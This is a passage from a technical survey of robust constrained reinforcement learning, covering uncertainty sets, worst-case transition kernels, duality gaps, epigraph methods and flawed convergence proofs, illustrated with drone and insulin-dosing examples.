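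Grand-Clément explains why this works by treating the search for the worst kernel as a second MDP. The original policy is fixed, and the "actions" in each state are the permitted transition probabilities. In an ordinary MDP, the action chosen in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, and rectangularity lets transition probabilities be chosen independently across states in the same way.

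For a contamination set of size $\delta$, the maximum has a closed form:

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') = (1-\delta)\sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\,V(s') + \delta \max_{s'} V(s')$$

In the glucose example this is $0.95 \times 1.5 + 0.05 \times 40 = 3.425$. Wang and colleagues use the corresponding formula with a minimum for rewards and utilities. For a KL set of radius $\varepsilon$, the search over distributions reduces to a search for a single number:

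$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_p[V] = \min_{\beta>0}\Big[\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{\beta V}\big] + \frac{\varepsilon}{\beta}\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the entropic risk measure from the previous section, so planning for the worst kernel in a KL set is closely related to risk aversion under the nominal kernel. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) uses the equivalent formula for rewards and trains a neural network to estimate the extra number.

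Without rectangularity, even checking one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Grand-Clément proves this by turning a known hard problem, whether a network has a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, into a question about one policy's worst return. Checking a policy against a finite list of simulators is easier, because an operator can run it in each one. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a nearly optimal policy for such a list can be NP-hard. They also list robust constrained MDPs with rectangular sets among the hard cases, so rectangularity makes it practical to check a limit but not necessarily to find the best policy that meets it.

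### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Rectangular sets include combinations of errors that cannot occur together. Mankowitz and colleagues note that the transition model can also change at every time step. A patient's sensitivity to insulin affects every state, but a rectangular set built from a range of sensitivities includes a patient who responds strongly whenever glucose is low and weakly whenever it is high. A policy that is safe for this impossible patient may give real patients too little insulin.

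The drone has a similar problem if the forecast limits the average gust probability along the route to 0.12, although it may reach 0.2 in any one place. A rectangular set leaves out the average limit and allows 0.2 everywhere, so the fifty-step flight could use up to 60 units and fails. With the average limit included, it uses at most 56 and passes. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives such a shared error budget as an example of a non-rectangular set. The paper's narrower sets are less conservative, but the bound on the algorithm's losses during learning is worse.

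Errors in statistical estimates also tend to be linked. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists joint confidence regions and maximum-likelihood estimates among the natural sources of non-rectangular sets, and says that Bellman-type equations typically fail for them. A designer can enclose such a set in a rectangular one, which makes the calculation feasible but the result more cautious.

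Contamination can be even more extreme because, at every step, it allows a small chance $\delta$ of a jump to the worst state anywhere in the problem. With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of at least one jump in 100 steps is 99.4 percent, so a drone hovering above its base has to plan for suddenly being at the far edge of the map with an empty battery.

Rectangular sets are easiest to justify when the errors all push in the same direction. If we know only that the gust probability is at most 0.2, the worst kernel has a gust probability of 0.2 everywhere, which could occur on a windy day. A set that assumes certain errors cannot coincide also gives no protection if they do.

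Several kinds of set allow some links between errors while keeping the calculation manageable, but none fully solves the problem. An s-rectangular set can link the actions within a state but treats different states independently. Kitamura and colleagues also describe *r-rectangular* sets, in which every transition is a known mixture of a few unknown factors, as a way to reduce excessive caution. Grand-Clément shows that they often don't reduce it. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, every memoryless policy has the same worst return as under the larger sa-rectangular set that ignores the links. The same holds for costs. This happens because a factor's worst value depends only on the future values of the next states, so it is the same wherever that factor appears.

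Another approach limits how many times the transition probabilities can depart from the nominal model. If the gust probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.2 on at most 20 of the 50 steps, the average is exactly 57 units and the flight passes. But a policy that adapts during the flight needs to know how many departures have already happened. Grand-Clément questions whether it could know this, because a drone can detect a gust but not whether its probability was 0.1 or 0.2.

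Learning about the environment during use can reduce the need for caution. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible kernels and two actions. At every second step, one action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the kernel determines which. For a policy without memory, the best worst-case strategy is to choose at random, which earns 24.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A policy that tries one action and then uses whichever proved right earns 49.3, close to the maximum of 49.7.

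The advantage disappears if the set also includes the kernel halfway between the two, under which each action works half the time. More generally, if the set is convex and rectangular and there are no cost limits, some policy without memory is always optimal. In this kind of robust planning, learning how a particular patient responds to insulin therefore doesn't improve the best achievable worst-case performance, although such learning is a large part of a doctor's work in the first weeks of treatment.

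### Training over many simulators

A designer can train the policy in many different kernels instead of planning for the worst one. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez call this domain randomisation and list two other approaches. One trains a second policy to make the environment as difficult as possible, which works only if the two policies stay fairly evenly matched. The other replaces the average with a different statistical measure.

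Randomising the simulator does not necessarily make a policy more cautious. Suppose each training flight has a gust probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2, and the limit applies to the average over all flights. The average gust probability is 0.1, so the limit allows 51 steps, the same as in the nominal environment. At that distance, the policy breaks the limit in about 41 percent of the simulators.

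A limit on tail risk over models is stricter. It averages the expected cost over the worst fraction of simulators, applying the conditional value at risk from the previous section to simulators instead of episodes. For the worst half, the average gust probability is 0.15 and the drone can go 49 steps. For the worst tenth, it is 0.19 and the drone can go 47 steps, the same as under full worst-case planning. The designer has to choose the fraction and the distribution of simulators, and a limit on the worst tenth gives little protection if severe weather is much rarer in the simulators than in reality.

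How often the simulator changes also matters. Grand-Clément shows that if the designer draws a new kernel independently at every step, only the average kernel affects the expected return. Randomising the gust probability at each step would therefore reproduce the nominal environment. If the designer instead keeps one kernel for the whole flight, a policy with memory can learn about the wind and respond, but finding the best such policy is intractable in general, even with only two kernels.

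### Errors in what the agent observes

A change in dynamics alters what happens after an action, as when a patient responds more strongly than expected to a dose. An observation error makes the agent choose its action from wrong information. If a glucose monitor shows 80 mg/dL when the true value is 65, the policy may give a dose that would be safe at 80, even if the model of the patient is perfect. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez found that several earlier definitions of robust reinforcement learning cover only uncertainty in the dynamics, and they broadened theirs to include all the information the agent receives. Satheesh and colleagues test the two kinds of error separately, along with noise in the actions.

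An uncertainty set of kernels does not cover observation errors unless the state includes both the true glucose and the reading. In that case, the policy can use only the reading, but the robust Bellman equation above assumes that the policy can use the whole state. A biased sensor also affects the evaluation. For example, a monitor that reads too high makes time below 70 look shorter than it is.

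A safety margin can compensate for a simple observation error. If the drone's battery gauge may overstate the charge by 3 units, the operator can lower the limit from 57 to 54. With a gust probability of up to 0.2, this reduces how far the drone can go from home from 47 steps to 45.

### How large should the set be?

Satheesh and colleagues call the size of the set the "robustness budget". In their simulated robot tasks, policies trained with a small budget performed poorly when conditions changed, while a large budget made learning less stable and the policies too cautious. They therefore start with a small set and enlarge it during training, but the designer still has to choose the final size.

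Data can provide that size when the uncertainty comes from having too few observations. Suppose an operator's flight logs show gusts on 10 percent of steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives an upper limit on the true probability with 95 percent confidence, provided that the steps are independent:

| Steps in the logs | Upper limit on gust probability | Furthest distance from home |
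|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.222 | 46 steps |
| 400 | 0.161 | 49 steps |
| 10,000 | 0.112 | 51 steps |

A larger model needs a wider uncertainty set for the same overall confidence, because each state-action pair adds estimates that could be wrong. For the insulin controller described earlier, which has 1.92 million pairs, even bounding only one probability per pair requires each bound to be about 2.4 times as wide as it would be for a single pair. In the rectangular worst case, all of these estimates are wrong in the most harmful direction at once.

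Grand-Clément shows that if the uncertainty set contains the true kernel with probability 95 percent, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case return with at least that probability. The same reasoning applies to a limit on cost. The actual probability may be higher, since the policy can also perform well when the true kernel is outside the set.

The guarantee covers only kernels in the uncertainty set. For example, with a gust probability of 0.3, which lies outside it, the 47-step flight uses 61 units on average. If the real kernel is only slightly outside the set, a bound similar to the earlier one for neural-network policies applies, but it is just as loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total variation distance of 0.001 per state-action pair from some kernel in the set can increase the worst-case share of time in unsafe states by almost 0.1.

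More data does not help if conditions have changed since the operator collected it. Ten thousand steps logged in summer can give a precise estimate of the summer gust probability, but an uncertainty set built around that estimate may still exclude the gust probability on an ordinary winter day.

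## Can one utility function cover both safety limits and a changed environment?

One utility function can state both requirements exactly, but the proofs that come with it cover only smoother functions. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Chen and colleagues presented a framework that combines general utilities with uncertainty sets. It has the form

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; f\big(d^{\pi,P}\big)$$

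where $d^{\pi,P}$ is the occupancy measure of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$. The function $f$ is a cost, so the maximum picks out the worst kernel in the uncertainty set.

### From one kernel to many

Take $f$ to be the earlier encoding, which equals the expected performance cost $\langle d, c_0\rangle$ if a policy meets every limit and plus infinity if it doesn't. Now fix a policy. If it meets every limit under every kernel, $f$ is finite throughout and its maximum is the worst performance cost. If it breaks any limit under any kernel, $f$ is infinite there, and so is the maximum. Therefore

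$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} f(d^{\pi,P}) = \begin{cases} \max_P \langle d^{\pi,P}, c_0\rangle & \text{if } \max_P \langle d^{\pi,P}, c_i\rangle \le \tau_i \text{ for every } i \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Provided that at least one policy meets every limit under every kernel, minimising this expression gives exactly the robust constrained MDP.

Under the insulin policy from the previous section, three simulated patients spent 60, 74 and 76 percent of the time in range, and 1, 3 and 6 percent below 70 mg/dL. With a 4 percent limit on low glucose, the three values of $f$ are −0.60, −0.74 and plus infinity, so the policy fails. With a 6 percent limit, all three are finite, and the worst is −0.60, from the patient who responds weakly to insulin. The encoding needs no additions to handle cases where the reward is worst in one patient and the cost is worst in another.

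Other choices of $f$ and $\mathcal{P}$ give problems that researchers had previously studied separately:

| Utility | One kernel | A set of kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Robust reinforcement learning |
| Infinite beyond the limits | Constrained | Robust constrained |
| Linear, plus a bonus for random actions | Entropy-regularised | Robust entropy-regularised |
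| The bonus for random actions alone | Pure exploration | Robust pure exploration |

### The two-phase algorithm

Chen and colleagues give two algorithms for convex utilities. The more general one treats the environment almost as a second policy, which "chooses" the next state. If $\xi$ stands for the kernel's adjustable parameters and $z$ for the shadow reward, the gradient with respect to the kernel is

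$$\nabla_\xi f \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t z(s_t,a_t) \sum_{h\le t} \nabla_\xi \log P_\xi(s_{h+1}|s_h,a_h)\Big]$$

This gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, with transition probabilities in place of action probabilities. An algorithm can estimate both gradients from simulated runs, as long as it can vary the simulator's transition probabilities.

In the original phase, the algorithm holds the kernel fixed and improves the policy until it is nearly optimal for that kernel. It then moves the kernel one step in the direction that raises the cost, and repeats. At the end, it picks one of the visited kernels at random. This procedure searches for a kernel that is bad even for a policy tailored to it. The robust problem reverses this order, because the designer must commit to a policy before learning which kernel is real.

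To deal with that order, the corrected phase subtracts a penalty proportional to $\|\xi - \tilde\xi\|^2$, where $\tilde\xi$ is the kernel from the original phase. The penalty is strong enough that each policy has a single worst kernel. The algorithm finds this kernel by gradient ascent, then takes one step on the policy. Chen and colleagues prove that at the end the penalty has almost no effect on the gradients, so the result is also nearly stationary for the original problem.

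"Stationary" means that the gradients for the policy and the kernel are both close to zero, after allowing for the boundaries of their sets, but the kernel may not be the worst one. Suppose a drone should spend 8 percent of its time over a field, the utility penalises the squared difference from that target, and the wind alone sets the actual share, anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. Starting from 5 percent, gradient ascent on the penalty lowers the share to 0, where the penalty is 0.0064, and stops. The worst share is 20 percent, with a penalty of 0.0144. In a safety problem, such a search could miss a kernel that breaks the limit.

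The number of simulated steps that the theorem requires for gradients of size $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{\log^2\!\big(1/((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^{25}\,\varepsilon^{10}}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the denominator gives $10^{25} \times 10^{10} = 10^{35}$ steps, ignoring logarithms and an unspecified constant. The exponents come from nested loops. The proof requires, again without logarithms and constants, $10^{12}$ rounds, $10^8$ policy steps per round, $10^{14}$ runs per policy step to estimate the gradient, and 10 time steps per run. A simulator producing a billion steps per second would need about $3 \times 10^{18}$ years for that many steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in most of the earlier examples, the total is $10^{60}$ steps.

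These numbers are upper bounds, and the algorithm may need far fewer steps. Chen and colleagues ran it on a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$, using hand-tuned settings instead of the theorem's. These settings add up to about 31 million steps, and the run took an hour and a half. The combined gradient started at about 0.0054 and fell by about 15 percent, which is rather weak evidence of convergence. The utility was an entropy with no safety limit. Its printed formula seems to have a sign error, since it minimises the entropy that exploration should maximise.

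### Checking every corner of the set

The other algorithm is designed to find the global optimum. It requires an s-rectangular uncertainty set with flat sides, such as an L1 or L∞ ball, so the permitted transition probabilities in each state form a shape with finitely many corners, or *vertices*. A vertex of the whole set combines one vertex from each state.

For a fixed policy and a convex utility, at least one worst kernel is a vertex. Suppose a worst kernel isn't at a corner in some state, so its probabilities there are a blend of a corner and another permitted point. Chen and colleagues show that its occupancy measure is then a blend of the occupancy measures that those two alternatives produce. Because the utility is convex and neither alternative can exceed the maximum, both must equal it. The kernel can therefore move to the corner in that state without lowering the cost, and repeating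 this state by state leads to a vertex.

At every iteration, the vertex algorithm calculates the occupancy measure, utility and gradient for each vertex. It keeps the vertices whose utility is close to the worst, then looks for one small policy change that lowers the utility under all of them. Following the gradient for the worst vertex alone could raise the utility under the next worst. According to the theorem, the policy's worst-case utility after $K$ iterations exceeds the best possible by at most an amount proportional to $1/K$, plus any error in the search for these policy changes.

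The difficulty is the number of vertices, which is $10^{20}$ for 20 states with 10 vertices each. At a billion vertices per second, one iteration would take about 3,200 years. Ten per state is a low estimate. An L1 ball around a distribution over 20 next states has 380 vertices, one for each way to move the permitted probability from one outcome to another. If two actions share the budget, each state has 760 vertices and the whole set has about $4 \times 10^{57}$. Chen and colleagues leave reducing this enumeration and handling large and continuous state spaces to future work.

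### What carries over to safety limits

The result about vertices still holds, although the argument above assumed a finite maximum. Each safety cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so it has a worst kernel at a vertex. If a policy exceeds a limit under any kernel, it also exceeds that limit at some vertex. If it stays within the limits under every kernel, the encoding is linear over the whole set and the original argument applies. A hospital could therefore check a policy against the vertices alone. In practice it wouldn't list them, because a robust Bellman equation can find the worst value of each cost one state at a time.

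The convergence theorems for the two-phase and vertex algorithms don't apply to this encoding because both require more smoothness than it has. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 8 confirms that all their assumptions can hold together, but only for the utility with a bonus for random actions and its special cases, which include an ordinary linear cost but no version with a limit.

Even there, the conditions are demanding. Under every action, the probability of moving from any state to any other in a single step must exceed the radius of the uncertainty set. A drone would need some chance of crossing the whole map in one step. The earlier insulin controller has 192,000 states, so its smallest transition probability can be at most 1 in 192,000, and the radius must be below 0.0000053. An L1 set that small allows almost no difference between the simulator and the patient. The example in Proposition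 8 also bounds the policy's parameters, but the theorem for the vertex algorithm assumes they are unbounded.

A designer could replace the jump with a finite penalty, such as $w$ times the square of the excess cost. This restores smoothness but permits some excess. With a single kernel, the excess at the optimum is $\mu^*/(2w)$, where $\mu^*$ is the Lagrange multiplier for the slightly looser limit that the policy meets. If the multiplier is 50, keeping time in low glucose within 0.1 percentage points of its limit requires a weight of 25,000. A weight this large also increases the constants in the sample bound.

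### One direction for every kernel?

The $1/K$ rate has another problem, with or without safety limits. The rate relies on the claim in Proposition 7 that, from any policy, a single direction of change works for every kernel in the set. If the current policy has a higher cost than the robust optimum, a small step in that direction should reduce the cost.

The proof blends the occupancy measures of the current policy and the robust optimum, then takes the direction towards the policy that produces this blend. In each state, that policy weights the two original policies by how much time each spends there. Those times depend on the transition kernel, so the explicit formula in Chen and colleagues' appendix includes it. The argument therefore finds a direction for each kernel, but the proposition needs one direction that works for all of them.

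A small example shows that a shared direction may not exist. A drone flies two legs and chooses a low or a high route on each. Let $x$ and $y$ be its probabilities of flying high on the first and second legs. Each leg can independently have weather of type A or type B:

- On the first leg in weather A, flying low costs 1 and ends the flight, while flying high costs 0.25 and leads to the second leg. In weather B, flying low costs 2, flying high costs 0.5, and both lead to the second leg.
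- On the second leg, flying low costs 2 in weather A and nothing in weather B. Flying high costs 1 in either.

Leaving aside discounting, the robust optimum is to fly high on both legs, for a worst-case cost of 1.5. Now start from $x = y = 0.5$:

| Weather on both legs | Expected cost | At $x=y=0.5$ | At $x=y=1$ | Slopes in $x$ and $y$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 + x(1.25 - y)$ | 1.375 | 1.25 | 0.75 and −0.5 |
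| B | $2 - 1.5x + y$ | 1.75 | 1.5 | −1.5 and 1 |

Flying high on both legs is better in either weather. But the slopes point in exactly opposite directions, so any small change either lowers the cost in one weather and raises it in the other, or leaves both unchanged to first order. The paper's assumptions exclude the zero-probability transitions in this example, but the same conflict can occur with small positive probabilities and slightly adjusted costs.

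The example contradicts Proposition 7 as stated, but it doesn't show that the vertex algorithm fails, because the algorithm needs a shared direction only for the kernels that are nearly the worst. At the starting point, the worst combination is weather B followed by weather A, with a cost of 2.75, so the algorithm would ignore both rows of the table once its tolerance is small. The $1/K$ rate remains unproven without a separate argument for the near-worst kernels. Chen and colleagues cite other global convergence results for robust problems with linear utilities and no limits, so the gap matters most for the utilities that their framework adds. Even a repaired proof could not make the method fast in general, because robust constrained problems are NP-hard.

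### Treating the prices as uncertain

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the kernel fixed and treats the utility as uncertain, because the designer may have specified it wrongly. For instance, two doctors might disagree about how much worse a glucose reading of 50 is than one of 65, and a cautious policy should do well under either view.

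Constrained reinforcement learning fits this framework if the Lagrange multipliers are the uncertain part:

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{\mu\in M}\; \Big[\langle d^\pi, c_0\rangle + \sum_{i} \mu_i\big(\langle d^\pi, c_i\rangle - \tau_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is a bounded set of multipliers. If the multipliers were unbounded, the maximum would again give the plus-infinity encoding. Liu and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that this problem is equivalent to the constrained one if Slater's condition holds and $M$ is any closed, bounded, convex set that contains an optimal multiplier.

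Their proof establishes only that the two problems have the same optimal value. The earlier drone, which may fly fast at most 30 percent of the time, shows that the optimal policies can differ. At its optimal multiplier of 0.8, every policy scores the same, so a set $M$ containing only that value doesn't rule out flying fast all the time. If $M$ runs from 0 to 0.8, every policy that flies fast at least 30 percent of the time still gets the optimal score of −0.44. If $M$ runs from 0 to 1, exceeding the limit lowers the score, and the only optimal policy is to fly fast exactly 30 percent of the time. So $M$ has to extend past the optimal multiplier. The large ball that Liu and colleagues suggest as an example does this, and a designer can use the bound from Slater's condition to make it large enough.

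Their main convergence theorem doesn't cover this case either. It requires the utility to be strongly concave in its uncertain part (curving downward by at least a fixed amount), but the Lagrangian is linear in each multiplier. Subtracting a small multiple of $\mu^2$ would add the curvature, but it would also let the policy slightly exceed its limit, as in Montenegro and colleagues' method. For a finite table with a known kernel, Liu and colleagues give a method that works directly on occupancy measures and whose proof relies only on ordinary concavity, though a linear programme already solves that problem exactly.

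One experiment applied the main algorithm to safety training for Pythia-70m, a language model that is tiny by current standards, with 70 million parameters. The goal was to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping its safety cost within a limit, using a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and safety. The combined score, which adds the weighted safety cost to the performance cost, fell steadily and then levelled off. This is evidence that the algorithm converged, but not that the model met the safety limit, because the sum can fall while the safety cost stays above the limit.

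Taking the maximum over kernels and bounded multipliers together would combine the two frameworks and keep the utility finite, but a low ceiling on the multiplier can hide a violation. In the earlier example of three simulated patients and a 4 percent limit, with the multiplier capped at 5, the weak responder scores −0.60 and the nominal patient −0.74. The strong responder breaks the limit by 2 percentage points and scores $-0.76 + 5 \times 0.02 = -0.66$. The worst score is still −0.60, the same as if the policy were safe for everyone, because the patient with too much low glucose also has the best time in range. The violation changes the score only if the ceiling is above 8. A safe policy with a worst-case time in range of 55 percent ranks higher than this one only if the ceiling is above 10.5, and a designer can't calculate that figure without knowing how both policies perform in each patient.

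## Why do standard methods lose their guarantees in the robust problem?

Primal-dual methods for a fixed environment rely on one piece of arithmetic. With a single transition kernel, putting a price $\mu$ on the cost turns reward and cost into one return:

$$J_r(\pi) - \mu J_c(\pi) = J_{r-\mu c}(\pi)$$

Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that return. In the robust problem, the reward and the cost can have different worst kernels, and the equation becomes an inequality:

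$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P) - \mu \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_c(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_{r-\mu c}(\pi,P)$$

With a penalty weight of 5 on time below 70 mg/dL, the earlier insulin policy scores 0.55, 0.59 and 0.46 on its three simulated patients. The robust problem combines the lowest time in range (60 percent) with the highest time below 70 (6 percent), which gives 0.30, a score that no patient has.

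With a rectangular set, robust Bellman equations can still evaluate a fixed policy, but the standard way of improving it can fail. In an ordinary MDP, an algorithm can choose the best action in each state given the current values. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2024) proves that these greedy choices are not optimal in general once constraints and robustness are combined, whatever reasonable Bellman-type update the algorithm uses.

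### Blends that no policy can produce

The earlier proof of strong duality also fails, because it needs every blend of two occupancy measures to be the occupancy measure of some policy. The robust problem uses the *robust occupancy measure*, which is the occupancy measure of a policy under its own worst kernel. Wang and colleagues prove that the set of these measures need not be convex.

For example, suppose the wind carries a drone into either a north or a south valley, and the uncertainty set allows both. Flying high has no cost in either valley, while flying low has a cost of 1 in the north and 2 in the south. If a policy flies low in only one valley, the worst-case wind always carries the drone into that valley. An equal blend of the occupancy measures of these two policies would have the drone flying low in each valley half the time. Only a policy that flies low in both valleys could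 produce that blend, but its worst-case wind always carries the drone south, where flying low has a higher cost, so no policy has the blend as its robust occupancy measure.

This removes the usual proof of strong duality, but another proof might still have existed.

### A problem with a duality gap

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) settled the question with a problem with two states and two actions. In drone terms, the states are "in the air" and "on the pad". In the air, the drone can stay up or try to land. A landing attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the designer knows only that $q$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step on the pad, the drone takes off again.

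Each step in the air earns a reward of 1, for filming, and has a cost of 1, for heat in the motors. The discount factor is 0.5, so neither total can exceed 2. If the drone tries to land with probability $x$, its discounted time in the air, $V$, satisfies

$$V = 1 + 0.5\,\big[(1-qx)\,V + qx \cdot 0.5\,V\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{4}{2+qx}$$

The reward is lowest when landing is easy ($q = 0.75$), and the cost is highest when landing is hard ($q = 0.25$). The two worst values are therefore

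$$R(x) = \frac{16}{8+3x}, \qquad C(x) = \frac{16}{8+x}$$

Let the cost limit be $17/9$, or about 1.889. The drone must then try to land with probability at least $8/17$, and the best feasible reward is 1.7.

Now put a price on the cost and maximise $R(x) - \mu\,(C(x) - 17/9)$. The lowest value of the dual problem comes at a price of $27/11$, or about 2.45:

| Policy | Worst reward | Worst cost | Priced score |
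|---|---|---|---|
| Never try to land ($x=0$) | 2 | 2 | 1.727 |
| Best feasible policy ($x=8/17$) | 1.7 | 1.889 | 1.7 |
| Always try to land ($x=1$) | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.727 |

The dual value is $19/11$, and the duality gap is $19/11 - 17/10 = 3/110$, or about 0.027. In the earlier example with one kernel, the right multiplier at least made the safe policy tie for the highest score, but no multiplier does so here. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the penalized score either moves in one direction or falls and then rises, so the highest score is always at an endpoint, where the policy either breaks the limit or gives up reward.

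Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, $21/22$, but for a limit that no policy can meet, because their formula would require the drone to try to land with probability 8. The limit of $17/9$ keeps their construction and makes the problem feasible.

The gap depends on how uncertain the designer is about $q$. If $q$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55 and the limit is again halfway between the two extreme costs, the gap falls to about 0.004. If $q$ is known exactly, the gap is zero. A positive gap removes the standard reason to expect a primal-dual algorithm to reach the optimum, though Ma and colleagues also note that it does not rule this out.

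### Drawing a policy before each episode

Zhang and colleagues restore strong duality by having the agent draw one deterministic policy at random before each episode and follow it to the end. They define the value of a distribution over policies as the average of the policies' worst-case values. This average is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two distributions mixes their values in the same proportions, and the duality gap is zero whenever Slater's condition holds.

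In the landing example, using a fair coin flip to choose between "never try to land" and "always try to land" gives an average reward of 1.727 and an average cost of exactly $17/9$. This mixture achieves the dual value without exceeding the cost limit. The averages are also cautious, because they use a separate worst-case kernel for each policy, while both policies would face the same kernel in the real environment.

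Ma and colleagues object that the lottery changes the problem. The standard problem is to find one policy, which may randomise at every step, while the lottery chooses among deterministic policies once per episode. Under the coin toss, half the flights follow a policy with an expected cost of 2 in the worst environment, and the other half offset this in the average. The policy with $x = 8/17$ keeps the expected cost of every flight within the limit. If each patient were one episode, a hospital using the lottery would knowingly assign some patients an unsafe policy, which would be hard to defend even if the average cost were low.

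Merging the lottery into a single policy doesn't solve this, because averaging action probabilities does not average returns (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*). Here the merged policy would try to land half the time and earn 1.684, less than the lottery and slightly less than the best ordinary policy.

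The lottery still requires finding the best policy for each setting of the Lagrange multipliers, which is hard. Zhang and colleagues solve this problem for contamination sets, provided that there is a failure state, such as a crash, that is the worst possible outcome for the reward and for every safety requirement. The reward and the safety requirements then share a worst-case transition kernel, so the weighted sum of their values is again a single return. Robustness then amounts to shortening the horizon by replacing the discount factor $\gamma$ with $\gamma(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the size of the contamination. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the new factor is 0.9405, and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about 17.

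### Conflicting gradients

Suppose that the gap is zero and someone supplies the right price. An algorithm still has to find the best policy at that price, and Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient steps can get stuck. Their example has four equally likely starting states, two actions and two kernels. Both the objective and the constraint are costs, the price is 1, and a small number $\delta$ tilts the costs towards the second action. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.09$, the worst-case values are:

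| Policy | Performance cost | Safety cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.04 | 1.42 | 2.45 |
| Always the second action | 1.42 | 1.09 | 2.51 |

At the second policy, the first kernel is the worst for performance and the second is the worst for safety. A small shift towards the first action lowers the performance cost under the first kernel but raises the safety cost under the second by slightly more. Every small change therefore makes the sum worse, although a complete switch would improve it. With only one kernel, the two gradients add up to the gradient of a single return. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, any stationary point of that return is optimal, so this problem can't occur.

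Kitamura and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the trap to every discount factor. It also shows that, for some constraint limit, a Lagrange multiplier of 1 solves the dual problem, so the trap isn't the result of a badly chosen multiplier. The theorem's lower bound on the loss is $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which the construction gives if $\delta$ is $\gamma/12$ instead of the printed $\gamma/4$.

### The epigraph form and its erratum

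Their proposed way out was to stop adding gradients together. The designer picks a target $y$ for the performance cost, treats it as one more limit, and looks at the largest excess over any limit:

$$\Delta_y(\pi) = \max\Big\{\max_{P} J_{c_0}(\pi,P) - y,\;\; \max_{P} J_{c_1}(\pi,P) - b_1,\;\dots,\;\max_{P} J_{c_m}(\pi,P) - b_m\Big\}$$

The target is achievable if some policy brings this excess to zero or below. The best performance cost is the lowest achievable target. This is the *epigraph form* of the problem, and it has no duality gap because it uses no Lagrange multipliers.

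A bisection search finds the lowest target by repeatedly halving the range. In the landing example, the target is a reward between 0 and 2, so the search looks for the highest achievable value. Targets of 1 and 1.5 are achievable, 1.75 is not, 1.625 and 1.6875 are, and 1.71875 is not. These six tests narrow the answer to a range about 0.03 wide that contains the true value of 1.7. To test each target, an inner loop finds the limit exceeded by the most and takes a gradient step to reduce only that excess.

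Kitamura and colleagues originally claimed that $\Delta_y$ has no bad stationary points if every state has some chance of being the starting state. They used this claim to derive their main corollary, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal can be found with a number of robust evaluations that grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This would have been the first such guarantee for the robust constrained problem.

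They have since added an erratum acknowledging that the proof is wrong and the corollary is false. The mistake concerns cases where two limits are equally violated. Suppose their gradients with respect to some parameter are $-1$ and $1$. Each gradient alone shows how to reduce its own violation, but their equal blend is zero, so the point is stationary and no small step reduces both violations. The proof assumed that blending gradients could never make a point look more stationary than the best single gradient does. The conflict that the epigraph form was meant to avoid therefore returns wherever two violations tie.

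The 2024 paper was itself meant to correct an error in a 2023 proof by Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik for robust problems without constraints. The 2023 proof bounded a nonnegative quantity by a nonpositive one. Neither guarantee holds in general.

The erratum does not affect the epigraph form, which still describes the problem exactly, or the bisection search, which works given a reliable answer at each step. It does not affect the experimental results either, but these are limited evidence because they come from random problems with five or seven states and five limits, far smaller than any insulin-control problem. The epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with low cost in every setting. A primal-dual method failed to find a feasible policy in one robust setting, and averaging its policies failed in another.

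### A trap with two kernels

The erratum refers to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, the April 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, this time with a different group of co-authors. It contains an explicit trap for local search, with two kernels and no safety limit at all. A drone version has two landing pads and a hazard between them:

| | Weather A | Weather B |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Go to the north pad, or stay there | Go to the south pad, or stay there |
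| Second action | From the north pad, fly through the hazard to the south pad. At the south pad, stay | From the south pad, fly through the hazard to the north pad. At the north pad, stay |

Each step in the hazard costs 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The drone starts at each pad with probability 0.45 and in the hazard with probability 0.1. If it always takes the first action, it never enters the hazard after the start, and its expected cost is 0.1 in either weather. If it always takes the second action, it may have to cross the hazard once, and its expected cost is 0.505.

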